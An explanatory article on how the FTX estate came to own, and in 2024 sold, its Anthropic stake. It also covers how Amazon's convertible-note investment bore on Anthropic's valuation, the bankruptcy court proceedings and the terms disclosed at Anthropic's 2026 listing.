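# Amazon's investment in Anthropic, Anthropic's valuation, and the FTX estate's sale of its Anthropic shares

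## How FTX came to own part of Anthropic, 2021 to mid-2023

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for its Claude models. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. In 2021 its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, put about $500 million into Anthropic, which was then little known. After the bankruptcy, court-supervised managers ran the assets of FTX and its affiliates (the FTX estate) for creditors, and in 2024 they sold the Anthropic shares in two batches for about $1.34 billion. Between the purchase and the sale, Amazon committed up to $4 billion to Anthropic, and the company's valuation rose about fourfold. How much of that rise came from Amazon, and how much the estate gained from it, depends partly on what Bankman-Fried bought.

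Dario Amodei, vice president of research at the AI laboratory OpenAI, and his sister Daniela, its vice president of safety and policy, left in December 2020. They founded Anthropic the next year and, as Confino (2023) recalls in *What is Anthropic?*, billed it as a "safer" AI developer. Its first large fundraising, the Series A round of May 2021, raised $124.6 million at $2.57 a share, according to *Anthropic stock*, a funding history that the share-trading platform Forge compiles from the company's certificates of incorporation. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined it. Both were prominent in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about catastrophes such as pandemics and uncontrolled AI.

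Bankman-Fried belonged to the same movement and said he was making money to give it away. He had worked at the trading firm Jane Street before starting his own, Alameda Research, in 2017 and founding FTX in 2019. He and Dario Amodei shared a concern about the risks of powerful AI, and mutual acquaintances introduced them shortly after Amodei left OpenAI (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, citing *The New York Times*). Anthropic then had about 40 staff and no public product. It also had no wealthy corporate backer, while OpenAI had Microsoft and DeepMind had Google.

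### What $500 million bought

Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026) cites the most exact figure for the purchase, from the bankruptcy court's papers: 44,539,240 Series B preferred shares (about 445 million after a later ten-for-one split), or about 13.56% of the company. Forge puts the Series B price at $11.23 a share, which gives a total of $500.2 million and matches the reported outlay to within the rounding of the price. Bankman-Fried therefore paid more than four times what the Series A investors had paid a few months before. He also supplied most of the $580 million that Anthropic announced for the round.

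Series B shares were preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary (common) shares lack. According to Forge, a Series B holder could get back the original price before common shareholders were paid if the company were wound up or sold, or could instead convert each preferred share into one common share. Being repaid first protects an investor when a company does badly. The conversion right matters when the company does well, because it makes a preferred share worth at least as much as a common one.

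FTX bought its stake in 2021, though published dates vary by more than a year. Huxiu gives October 2021 and Grigera Naón late 2021. Semafor's *FTX’s big AI bet could help bail out customers* places the purchase in the spring of 2022 because Anthropic announced the round only that April. CryptoSlate's *FTX pauses sale of stake in AI firm Anthropic* gives November 2022, which looks like a mistake. CoinDesk's *FTX Pauses Sale of $500M Stake in AI Firm Anthropic* (2023) reported that an internal FTX document listing the investment circulated before the November 2022 bankruptcy filing, and CryptoSlate probably confused the purchase date with the date of those events. Forge dates the whole Series B to February 2023, but it relies on corporate certificates, which a company may amend long after the first investor has paid.

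Accounts also differ on who held the shares, but the two names they give, Alameda and Clifton Bay, refer to the same FTX subsidiary. Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), the contract for the first batch of sales, lists the seller as Clifton Bay Investments LLC, "formerly known as Alameda Research Ventures LLC". In it, the company warrants that it owns the shares outright, which contradicts a guess that circulated after the collapse, that Bankman-Fried had held them personally.

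The contract is less direct about voting rights. Each buyer agreed to accept the "Operative Documents", the agreements that govern the seller's rights and duties as an investor in Anthropic, and any voting rights would be set out there. Dario Amodei has said in an interview that he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. Even with votes, a 13.5% stake would have been far too small for control. When FTX failed, some members of the Effective Altruism Forum feared that its stake might be a controlling one. In the thread *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic?*, one commenter answered that a company very rarely sells more than half of itself in a single funding round.

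### Valuation, dilution and convertible notes

If a company has 900 shares and an investor buys 100 new ones at $10 each, the company then has 1,000 shares and the investor owns 10% of it. The share price multiplied by all 1,000 shares is $10,000. This is called the post-money valuation because it includes the $1,000 the investor just put in.

The company then sells 250 more shares to somebody else, again at $10. The post-money valuation rises to $12,500, and the first investor's 100 shares are now 8% of the company. That fall in percentage is called dilution. The 100 shares are still worth $1,000, so the investor has neither lost money from the dilution nor gained any from the higher valuation. If the new shares had sold at $20, the dilution would have been the same, but the valuation would have been $25,000 and the investor's shares would have been worth $2,000.

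A lender then provides $1,000 through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares later. The conversion price is $20, so each $20 of the loan becomes one share. The company gets the cash immediately but issues no new shares until the note converts. The lender then receives 50 shares, the total rises from 1,250 to 1,300, and the first investor's stake falls from 8% to 7.7%. Some ownership calculations include those 50 shares before conversion and others don't, so two correct accounts of the same holding can give different percentages.

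### From 13.5% to 7.84%

In February 2024, the FTX estate asked the bankruptcy court to approve procedures for selling its stake, which its motion put at about 7.84% of Anthropic as of January (cryptonewz, 2024). The estate hadn't sold any shares, and its percentage had fallen only because the number of shares held by others had grown.

Some accounts overlook that the stake shrank as a percentage of Anthropic after the purchase. Unchained (2024), for instance, reports that Bankman-Fried bought 8% for $500 million, which would imply a 2021 valuation of about $6.3 billion. But 8% was the percentage left more than two years later. The original stake was 13.56%, which implies a valuation of about $3.7 billion.

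The decline can be traced with Forge's figures, because dividing a round's post-money valuation by its price per share gives the number of shares counted at that date. For the first and last rows below, the count is instead the 44.5 million FTX shares divided by the reported percentage.

| Date | Event | All shares counted | FTX shares as part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | FTX's purchase | 328 million | 13.56% |
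| February 2023 | Series B, as Forge dates it | 358 million | 12.4% |
| May 2023 | Series C | 405 million | 11.0% |
| October 2023 | Alphabet's Series D purchase | 485 million | 9.2% |
| January 2024 | Date of the estate's figure | 568 million | 7.84% |

Anthropic's share count thus grew by about 240 million after FTX invested, and Forge's list accounts for a little under half of that increase. About 36 million are Series B shares beyond the announced $580 million, since Forge lists the round at $981.5 million in total. Google probably bought most of these, because Confino reports that it invested $300 million in late 2022, and Forge includes Google's venture arm among the Series B investors. At $11.23 a share, $300 million would buy about 27 million shares, or 7.5% of the company, somewhat less than the 10% that the press estimated. Series C added about 40 million shares in May 2023, and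 Alphabet, Google's parent, bought 35 million more that October.

That leaves roughly 130 million shares unexplained. Employee stock and options are one likely source, since a company that is hiring fast sets aside more of both. Convertible notes are another, if the estate's percentage included shares that noteholders had yet to receive. The timing fits the second explanation fairly well. The share count grew by 83 million between October 2023 and January 2024, a period in which Forge lists no new round, and Amazon had by then paid in the first $1.25 billion of its commitment. But the match is rough, because Forge describes its valuations as estimates and the estate's advisers may have counted shares differently.

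### The collapse of FTX

In early November 2022, a press report on Alameda's balance sheet led FTX's customers to rush to withdraw their deposits. The run exposed a shortfall of about $8 billion in customer accounts. On 11 and 14 November, Bankman-Fried's companies, including the one that held the Anthropic shares, filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a failed company reorganise or sell its assets under court supervision. John J. Ray III replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive. Prosecutors later established that FTX had secretly passed customer deposits to Alameda, which spent them on risky trades, venture investments, expensive property and political donations.

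There is good evidence that FTX customers' money paid for the Anthropic shares. Ryan's *How Alameda Helped Bankrupt Crypto Lenders* reported that Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that he had pushed the firm to use customers' funds for investments in start-ups, among other things. Her testimony concerned start-up investments in general, but prosecutors wrote to the judge in October 2023 that the money for the Anthropic shares in particular had come from FTX customers. They asked the judge to keep the shares' rising value out of the trial as irrelevant. Their letter is one side's argument, though Ellison's testimony supports it and the jury went on to convict Bankman-Fried of fraud. The source of the money also mattered beyond the trial, because customers would later argue that shares bought with their money belonged to them and not to the estate.

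### The sale that stopped in June 2023

The Anthropic shares were an unusual asset for the estate's managers. Bankruptcy professionals usually sell factories, inventory and buildings, which lose value over time, so a quick sale is normally prudent. A stake in an AI company in 2023 might instead gain value. ChatGPT had come out within weeks of FTX's bankruptcy filing, and investors were competing to invest in the few companies that could build similar models.

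By early June the investment bank Perella Weinberg, which was advising the estate, was offering hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of the shares to potential buyers. Semafor, which broke the news, reported that the bankers were debating whether to sell everything or keep some in case AI valuations kept rising. They had a recent reason to hesitate. In March the estate had accepted $96 million for warrants (rights to buy at a set price) on 800 million units of an obscure cryptocurrency, which began trading two months later. By June the position would have been worth $730 million. Semafor's writers were divided over the Anthropic shares, and one doubted that bankruptcy trustees should be betting on the company's growth and thought larger rivals might crush it. The article also gave the opposing argument, that selling then could prove one of the great missed opportunities.

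Later that month Perella told bidders that the sale was on hold. Several of them had by then spent months examining private information about the stake, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Said to Halt Sale of Stake in Buzzy AI Startup Anthropic* (2023). The estate announced nothing, and CryptoSlate noted that the reports gave no reason for the pause. The estate may have wanted to wait for a better price, which would fit the bankers' debate earlier in the month, but low bids would explain the pause equally well.

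The price on offer was unattractive. In May 2023 Anthropic had raised about $446 million in its Series C round at $11.23 a share, the same price as in Series B. The post-money valuation still rose from $4.02 billion to $4.55 billion because there were more shares. As in the second case of the invented example, the company's valuation rose and the existing holder gained nothing. At the Series C price the FTX shares were worth $500.2 million, almost exactly what Bankman-Fried had paid. (Taking FTX's earlier 13.56% stake as a share of $4.55 billion gives $617 million, but that ignores the dilution in between.) A buyer might well have asked for a discount too, since the seller was bankrupt and the shares did not trade on any exchange. Because of the pause, the estate still held all 44.5 million shares in September, when Amazon announced its investment.

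## What Amazon's money did to Anthropic's valuation, September 2023 to 2024

On 25 September 2023, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Kando's *Corporate information*, a company database entry, records a first payment of $1.25 billion and a second of $2.75 billion. Amazon made the first payment immediately and the second in March 2024.

In return, Anthropic named Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, its main cloud provider and agreed to train and run future models on chips that Amazon designs. Some of Amazon's money would therefore return to Amazon as payment for computing. AWS customers could use Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models.

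In November 2024 Amazon committed another $4 billion, and Anthropic also made AWS its main partner for training models. Game Industry Library (2025), summarising one of Amazon's quarterly reports, lists instalments of $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and a planned $1.4 billion in the fourth, which leaves $1.3 billion for the first. The FTX estate had sold all its shares before this second agreement, so only Amazon's first agreement could have affected the price it received.

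Amazon invested all $8 billion through convertible notes, and neither company disclosed a valuation in September 2023. They may not have needed to agree on one. An investor who buys new shares must agree on a price, which implies a valuation, but a lender can leave the price for later. Cleary Gottlieb's *The State of the Convertible Bond Market* describes the standard arrangement for listed companies, in which each note converts into a predetermined number of shares. A private company's note can instead convert at a price based on the next funding round, often with a discount to reward the lender for investing early.

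### From $4.55 billion to $18.4 billion

Forge puts Anthropic's valuation at $4.55 billion in May 2023, four months before Amazon's announcement, including the money raised in the Series C. Kando gives the same figure but excludes that money, which would bring the total to about $5 billion.

In early October, about a week after Amazon's announcement, the press reported that Anthropic was in talks with Google and others to raise another $2 billion at a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion. Later that month, Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion, with $500 million upfront and $1.5 billion over time. As with Amazon's deal, the companies announced the amount but not a valuation.

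The relevant price for the FTX shares came from a smaller investment. In December, the press reported a $750 million round led by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, at $30 a share and a valuation of about $18.4 billion. Notice.co (2024), which tracks share prices of private companies, dates the round to January 2024 and gives a slightly lower valuation of $18.1 billion. Both valuations are below the range the press had reported in October.

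Some reports put Anthropic's valuation at $15 billion rather than $18.4 billion. The lower figure was most likely the pre-money valuation, which leaves out the new investment, but adding Menlo's $750 million gives only $15.75 billion. The two figures probably also count different shares. At $30 a share, $15 billion is 500 million shares and $18.4 billion is 613 million. The Menlo round accounts for 25 million of the 113 million difference, and many of the other 88 million may be shares that Amazon and Google would receive on converting their notes.

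From May 2023 to January 2024, Anthropic's valuation rose about fourfold, while the price of FTX's shares rose by a factor of 2.7, from $11.23 to $30. This raised the value of FTX's whole holding from about $500 million to about $1.34 billion. The valuation rose more than the share price because the number of Anthropic shares grew by about half.

### The price in Amazon's notes

For three years the public did not know what Amazon would pay per share. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 and published its financing contracts, but it blacked out several conversion prices, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Anthropic disclosed fuller terms on 17 November. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reported two conversion prices, about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, with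 the price depending on whether a note dates from 2023 or 2024.

Those prices are adjusted for Anthropic's ten-for-one share split in September 2026, which *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted in comparing the company's prospectus with its partners' filings. Without that adjustment, the prices were about $20.90 and $50.50, which can be compared directly with the $30 per share that buyers paid for the FTX shares.

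Technopolis News does not match the prices to particular payments. The doubtful case is the $2.75 billion of March 2024, which Amazon paid in 2024 under an agreement from 2023. The final prospectus gives enough information to work it out. According to Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, Amazon's outstanding notes had $6.2 billion of principal and converted into 1.84 billion shares, an average of $3.37 each. With prices of $2.09 and $5.05, only one division of the principal gives that number of shares:

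- about $2.2 billion at $2.09, which makes 1.05 billion shares
- about $4.0 billion at $5.05, which makes 0.79 billion shares

The $4.0 billion matches the full amount of the second agreement. Amazon paid only $1.25 billion in 2023, so at least $0.9 billion of the cheaper notes must come from the March 2024 payment. The lower price therefore applies to the 2023 agreement, including the money Amazon paid under it in 2024.

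Some of the first $4 billion probably converted at an even lower price. By the listing, Amazon had converted $1.8 billion of its notes into preferred stock. It had also bought $10 billion of preferred stock for cash in the second quarter of 2026, according to 董 in *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊*. Together these holdings became about 1.64 billion shares. At $2.09 a share, the converted notes would account for only 860 million of them. Amazon would then have paid about $13 each for the other 780 million, far below the $58.90 that investors in Anthropic's May 2026 round paid on the same basis. No source gives the price at which the earlier notes converted, so $20.90 is safer as an upper limit for the first agreement than as the price of every note in it.

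Even at $20.90 a share, Amazon paid about 30% less than the $30 paid by buyers of the FTX shares. The difference was especially large for Amazon's second payment, $2.75 billion in March 2024, because $30 was already the going price by then. But unlike those buyers, Amazon was lending directly to Anthropic, had a claim to repayment if it never converted the loan into shares, and had made its agreement before the Menlo round.

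### How much of the rise came from Amazon

Amazon's cash could directly explain only a small part of the rise in Anthropic's valuation. The valuation grew by nearly $13.9 billion between May 2023 and January 2024, and Amazon had paid $1.25 billion by then, about 9% of the increase. As the invented example showed, new cash does not by itself make existing shares worth more. If Amazon raised the price of FTX's Anthropic shares, it did so mainly by changing what other investors expected of Anthropic.

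Amazon's investment gave investors good reasons to expect more from Anthropic. By Forge's figures, Anthropic had raised about $1.55 billion in all its earlier rounds, and Amazon was offering up to $4 billion. Training a leading model took large numbers of advanced chips, which were scarce in 2023, and the agreement tied Anthropic to one of the few companies that could supply computing on that scale. Amazon's engineers and executives had also had a chance to examine the company before committing the money, which could give some reassurance to a venture capital firm deciding whether to pay $30 a share.

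Distribution probably mattered less at the time. In 2023, sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. By the first nine months of 2026, they made up about 44%. Investors in the Menlo round might have hoped for that growth, but it had not yet appeared in the accounts.

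The $20.90 conversion price may indicate Amazon's effect on the valuation if Amazon and Anthropic fixed it in September 2023. In that case, Amazon accepted a price 86% above May's before Google or Menlo made their autumn investments. With the roughly 485 million shares counted that October, $20.90 a share implies a valuation of about $10 billion. Amazon's private terms would then already have reflected about half of the rise in share price from $11.23 to $30.

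But the price may have come from the Menlo round instead. $20.90 is almost exactly 30% below $30, as it would be if the note converted at a 30% discount to the next round. If so, Amazon's agreement set no price of its own, and its terms don't show what the company was worth in September. The available accounts of the prospectus give the final conversion prices but don't explain how the companies arrived at them.

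Google's investment is the main rival explanation. Google had backed Anthropic since late 2022, months before Amazon did, and its October commitment was half the size of Amazon's. It brought the same kind of help, including cloud computing and its own AI chips. Amazon's announcement may have pushed Google to commit more, in which case some of Google's effect was due to Amazon. But Google could have invested again anyway, since it had a stake to protect and wanted Anthropic as a cloud customer.

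Investors were also paying more for AI companies generally. OpenAI's valuation roughly tripled during 2023 without Amazon's involvement, from about $29 billion early in the year to about $86 billion in a share sale under discussion that autumn. This suggests that Anthropic's shares would have gained a good deal without Amazon, although the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was backed by another wealthy cloud company, Microsoft.

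Share-price data can't separate these causes. According to Notice.co, Anthropic's share price rose 5% in the third quarter of 2023 and 97% in the fourth, to $30. Amazon announced its investment five days before the end of the third quarter, so nearly all of the market's response would have come in the fourth, the same quarter as Google's commitment and the reports of the Menlo round. In the first quarter of 2024, when Amazon paid the remaining $2.75 billion, the price fell 1%. That is weak evidence against a large effect from the cash itself, since investors had known for six months that the payment might come. Private shares also trade rarely, so a quarterly price may be based on very few sales.

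The market in FTX claims is no better as a test. FTX's creditors could sell their right to repayment to investors, and news that made the Anthropic shares more valuable should have raised the price. But the estate also held a lot of cryptocurrency, which rose steeply in value in the same months. A higher claim price in late 2023 could therefore reflect either asset, or growing confidence that the bankruptcy would end well.

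Amazon therefore probably contributed to the $30 price but was not solely responsible for it. The best evidence that it contributed substantially is the size of its commitment compared with everything Anthropic had raised before, though how much OpenAI gained over the same year is the best reason not to give Amazon most of the credit. Calculating Amazon's exact share would require knowing what Menlo would have paid if Amazon had not invested, and no published evidence establishes that.

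### What the notes became

Amazon gained far more from the notes after 2024 than it had by the time of the FTX sale. The notes let Amazon claim shares at the old prices, and those shares became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose. Amazon (2026) reported a $5.6 billion gain for 2025, mainly from notes that it had converted into nonvoting preferred stock. It reported a further $7.7 billion gain on its investments in private companies, mainly because that preferred stock had become more valuable. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. By 30 September, Amazon valued its whole position at $238.7 billion, including $146.2 billion of notes. Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion, nearly $16 billion less.

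When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were worth about $161 billion at the offer price of $83, and Lichtenberg puts its total investment at about $18 billion. The shares are Class N stock, which Anthropic issues mainly to business partners, and they carry no vote while Amazon owns them. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N stock generally becomes ordinary voting stock when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

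Amazon could not convert all its notes at the listing because its agreement lets it convert them only while its stake is at or below 12%, and it chose not to waive that limit. It can hold 14.6% of the shares in issue because, as 董 explains, the limit applies to a partly diluted count, which includes some shares Anthropic has yet to issue. The same holding is a smaller percentage of that larger count.

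The remaining notes would convert into another 1.55 billion shares, worth about $128 billion at the offer price, and would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%. Amazon can convert more at the end of each quarter if the limit leaves room, and Anthropic must repay in cash any notes still unconverted when they fall due. At $83 a share, each dollar Amazon lent at the $2.09 conversion price was worth about $40 in stock, and each dollar lent at $5.05 was worth about $16.

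## The court's approval and the two sales, February to June 2024

A bankrupt company generally needs a judge's permission to sell assets outside its everyday business. By early 2024 the FTX estate had won approval to sell six venture investments, filing a separate motion for each and waiting 20 to 25 days, according to FTX's *Disclosure Statement for Debtors’ Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* (2024), which explained its repayment plan to creditors. On 2 February 2024 the estate asked Judge John Dorsey, who oversaw the case in Delaware, to approve in advance the rules for selling its Anthropic shares, so that it could sell them in one or more batches without filing a new motion each time.

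Under the proposed rules, the estate could hold an auction or negotiate privately with qualified bidders. It would give notice of each sale on a standard form and use a sale order whose wording the judge had already seen. The estate blacked out its "Reference Price", the price it was seeking, arguing that publishing it could discourage higher offers. The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the estate also asked for a shortened timetable. Creditors had until 15 February to object, and the judge would hear the motion a week later.

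The estate told the court that shares in young AI companies could swing sharply in value and that it might have little time to sell while demand was high. Selling in portions would let it choose "optimal and appropriate" moments after Anthropic's own fundraising, according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*. Unchained reported that the estate also wanted to avoid further dilution. Volatility was a better reason to hurry than dilution, which does not by itself make a holding worth less. The estate's lawyers had told the court earlier that year that they expected to pay creditors in full, and a collapse in AI valuations would have made that harder.

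The new rules saved only a few days. The estate gave notice of the first sale on 22 March and received approval on 8 April, 17 days later. The larger benefit was probably that the main argument over the shares took place in February, before any buyer had signed a contract.

### The customers' objection

Four former FTX customers opposed the motion. They argued that FTX had bought the shares with embezzled customer funds, as prosecutors had said in October 2023. If so, the shares might belong to the customers, and the estate would have no right to spend the proceeds on anyone else.

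A bankruptcy estate includes only what the bankrupt company really owned. If a thief buys a painting with stolen money, a court can sometimes treat the thief as holding the painting in trust for the victim, an arrangement called a constructive trust. The victim doesn't have to share the painting with the thief's other creditors and can claim any increase in its value. An ordinary creditor can claim only the money owed. FTX customers' claims were fixed at their value on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, so owning the Anthropic shares could have entitled customers to the gain on them as well as to repayment.

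To win, victims normally have to trace their money into the asset they claim, which was hard at FTX. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that at a September 2023 hearing on selling the exchange's cryptocurrency, the estate's lawyers argued that the coins belonged to the estate because FTX had mixed customers' funds in a general account, so nobody could tell which customer owned which coins. FTX's terms of service said that customers "owned" their digital assets. But FTX argued in its disclosure statement that the terms lacked the other provisions needed to create a trust, and that the ownership wording didn't cover customers' cash.

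The objectors could reasonably answer part of this by pointing out that FTX itself had mixed the funds, and that it is easier to show that money came from customers as a group than to trace one person's deposit. But by that argument, the shares would have belonged to all customers, not just the four who objected, and FTX's other creditors would have been the main losers. Customers held about $9.1 billion of the roughly $11.2 billion in claims that the estate expected to accept. Even if all creditors had shared the proceeds in proportion to their claims, customers would have received about 82% of the money. Giving customers the whole $1.34 billion would therefore have taken about $245 million from the other creditors.

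The practical dispute at the hearing on 22 February was over the estate's plan to put the proceeds into a master account that also held money from other sources. Mixing the money could make a claim to particular shares very difficult to pursue. Andrew Dietderich, a lawyer for the estate, said it was selling everything and putting the money into "blended unsegregated accounts". He saw no difference between the customers' rights to the Anthropic money and their rights to any other proceeds, according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*.

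The two sides settled the point by changing the order. The customers' lawyer, David Adler of McCarter & English, obtained wording under which any property interest in the proceeds would attach to the selling company's interest in the master account. crypto.news' *FTX receives go-ahead to sell its stake in AI startup Anthropic* explains that the customers, in effect, let the sale go ahead and kept the right to argue later that the money was theirs.

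Dorsey called the order "appropriate", and the court entered it the next day. The order allowed the estate to sell under the proposed rules, but it did not choose a buyer, set a price or decide who owned the proceeds. In its May 2024 repayment plan, the estate proposed to settle the ownership question without a ruling, through an agreement that would give customers partial priority over other creditors.

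### The first sale

On 22 March the estate agreed to sell 29,465,891 shares, about two-thirds of its holding, for $884.1 million. The price per share was about half a cent above the $30 paid in the Menlo round.

The estate sold to 24 buyers, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The largest, ATIC Third International Investment Company, bought 16,664,167 shares, more than half the total, for $500 million. It belongs to Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund owned by the Abu Dhabi government, as cryptonewz reported. Funds managed by Fidelity, the American asset manager, bought nearly 1.5 million shares for just over $44 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The smaller buyers included the Ford Foundation and HOF Capital, a venture capital firm.

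Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer, bought about 3.3 million Anthropic shares from the FTX estate, 7.5% of what the estate had owned, for $100 million. Some later press accounts incorrectly report that it bought the whole stake.

Amazon and Alphabet were not among the prospective buyers, according to CryptoRank. Amazon had little reason to buy from the estate because its notes already let it acquire shares for at least $9 less per share.

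Three days after signing, the estate revised its notice so that it could also release any legal claims it had against Anthropic. The disclosure statement gives no reason for the change, but Anthropic may have wanted assurance that it would not be sued too. The estate was then suing several recipients of Bankman-Fried's money, including the owners of the investment firm K5, from whom it sought $700 million. The release probably cost creditors little. A company that has received money from a fraudster can often defend itself by showing that it gave fair value in return, and Anthropic had given shares that were now worth far more than FTX had paid.

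### Anthropic's say over foreign buyers

Private companies often restrict who may buy their shares. IEX, for example, had to waive its restrictions before the estate could sell its IEX shares. The estate told the court that it planned to work with Anthropic on the sale.

On the day the estate signed the first sale, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors, and one of CNBC's sources said executives had cited national security. Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds* and The Block repeated CNBC's report, so the claim depends on CNBC's anonymous sources alone. The three largest buyers in the first sale were not Saudi, which is consistent with the report but doesn't confirm it.

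Anthropic was deciding whom it would accept as a shareholder. CNBC described the decision as a refusal to take Saudi money, but Anthropic would have received none of it, because the buyers were paying FTX's creditors.

Anthropic evidently accepted an investor from Abu Dhabi. According to CryptoRank, it did not plan to challenge an investment by Mubadala. Nobody has publicly explained why Anthropic treated the two Gulf states differently. ATIC bought a little under 3% of Anthropic, and if Dario Amodei's account of the FTX shares is right, those shares carried no voting rights. Any security concern about such a stake would then have to involve something other than control, such as access to information or business ties with a foreign government.

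In September 2025, Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) called Middle Eastern sovereign wealth a source of capital that the company had previously ignored. That is true of Anthropic's own fundraising, although Abu Dhabi had already bought Anthropic shares through the FTX sale.

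### The second sale and the total

The estate had sold its last Anthropic shares by 1 June, according to CoinGape's *FTX Exchange No Longer Have A Stake In AI Startup Anthropic*. It received $30 a share again, for a total of just over $452 million. The largest buyer, the venture capital firm G Squared, bought 4.5 million shares for about $135 million, Bitcoinist reported.

The table uses the Series B price of $11.23 to divide the original cost between the two sales. The number of shares in the second sale is the number left after the first.

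| | Shares | Original cost | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | 29,465,891 | $330.9 million | $884.1 million |
| Second sale | 15,073,349 | $169.3 million | $452.3 million |
| Total | 44,539,240 | $500.2 million | $1,336.4 million |

The estate therefore received 2.67 times what Bankman-Fried had paid, a profit of about $836 million. A post quoted by Binance gives the total gain as $1.3 billion, but that is the proceeds before subtracting the cost. In its disclosure statement, the estate described the first sale as "a premium of over 267%" above the purchase price, but the sale price was 267% of the purchase price, so the premium was 167%.

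Anthropic's profit was an exception among the estate's investments. The estate sold a note from the financial company Dave for $71 million after FTX had paid $100 million, and one from the biotechnology company Helix for $5 million after FTX had paid $10 million. Both deals allowed for further payments if certain events occurred, but even the maximum further payment would have left a loss on the Helix note.

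The $1.34 billion that buyers paid for the estate's Anthropic shares was in line with the company's $18.4 billion valuation. Before the sales, the press often estimated the stake's value by multiplying the estate's 7.84% by Anthropic's valuation. At $18.4 billion, that method gives $1.44 billion, about $106 million more than the estate received, because the percentage and the valuation rely on different share counts. The estate held 7.84% of about 568 million shares, but a valuation of $18.4 billion at $30 a share implies about 613 million, of which the estate held 7.26%. New shares issued to Menlo could account for 25 million of the difference in share counts, if the estate calculated its percentage before that round.

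Using the lower valuation of $15 billion causes an error in the other direction. Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024) noted that the stake was worth more than $1 billion at either valuation. At $15 billion, it would have been worth about $1.18 billion. Multiplying the number of shares by the price per share avoids both errors.

### Whether $30 was a fair price

In March the estate had a recent benchmark for the price. Menlo's investors had agreed to pay $30 a share a few months earlier, and the price had barely moved since. The estate was selling 44.5 million shares, far more than the 25 million Anthropic had sold in that round. It sold without a discount, though a bankrupt seller with so much stock might have had to accept one.

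There were also signs that the estate could have asked for more. CNBC described investors as "clamoring" for the shares, and strong demand at a fixed price usually means that some buyers would pay more. The court had allowed an auction, but the disclosure statement describes the first sale as a single purchase agreement and mentions no auction. If Anthropic did exclude Saudi investors, it removed some very wealthy bidders. Anthropic received none of the proceeds, so it could care more about who its shareholders were than about the price, which was what mattered to creditors.

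Still, the estate had reason to keep Anthropic's cooperation. Buyers needed information about Anthropic, a private company, and assurance that it would recognise them as shareholders. An auction that Anthropic opposed might have attracted fewer bids or ended in a legal dispute. The reference price is blacked out and the rejected offers aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much a more open sale would have raised.

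The June price is harder to defend. By then the Menlo price was about five months old, and Anthropic had since received another $2.75 billion from Amazon and released its Claude 3 models, which competed with OpenAI's best. The estate had kept a third of its shares after March, which gave it a chance to sell them for more, but it accepted the same $30. But no later funding round had established a higher price, and the estate was trying to turn its assets into cash for creditors.

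Amazon's later notes suggest that Anthropic's share price rose fairly soon after the sales. The notes issued under the November 2024 agreement convert at about $50.50 a share, 68% more than the estate received in June. The comparison is uncertain because Amazon and Anthropic may have set the conversion price after November, and the estate could not have known that price when it sold.

The June decision also involved little money relative to what the estate had to distribute. Each extra dollar per share would have raised about $15 million. At $40 a share, the second sale would have raised another $151 million, about 1% of the $14.5 billion to $16.3 billion that the estate then expected to distribute.

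## What creditors received, and what the shares became worth by December 2026

Creditors received the $1.34 billion from the Anthropic shares as part of their general repayment. The estate first had to convert each customer's coins and cash into a single claim in dollars. American bankruptcy law values claims on the day of the filing, so the court used cryptocurrency prices from 11 November 2022. A customer with one bitcoin had a claim of about $16,900, regardless of later changes in bitcoin's price.

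Dorsey confirmed the repayment plan in October 2024. The estate would first pay certain taxes and the costs of the bankruptcy, such as lawyers' fees. Customers and other ordinary creditors would then receive the value of their claims on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, followed by interest at 9% a year. The Internal Revenue Service agreed to be paid after them on about $685 million of its tax claim. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, also agreed to collect $4 billion after them and to pass that money on to FTX's victims. Shareholders ranked behind all creditors.

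FTX.com, the international exchange, had also operated through a Bahamian company, which went into a separate liquidation. Cambridge (2024), in *Twenty-Third Affidavit of Kevin Cambridge*, reported that he and his fellow liquidators saw no realistic prospect of separating the company's affairs from its parent's. The managers of the two processes therefore let FTX.com customers choose where to claim. By the August 2024 deadline, customers had filed 41,264 claims in the Bahamas, on accounts worth $754.5 million according to FTX's records. About 82% of these claims were for $10,000 or less. Everyone else stayed in the American process by default.

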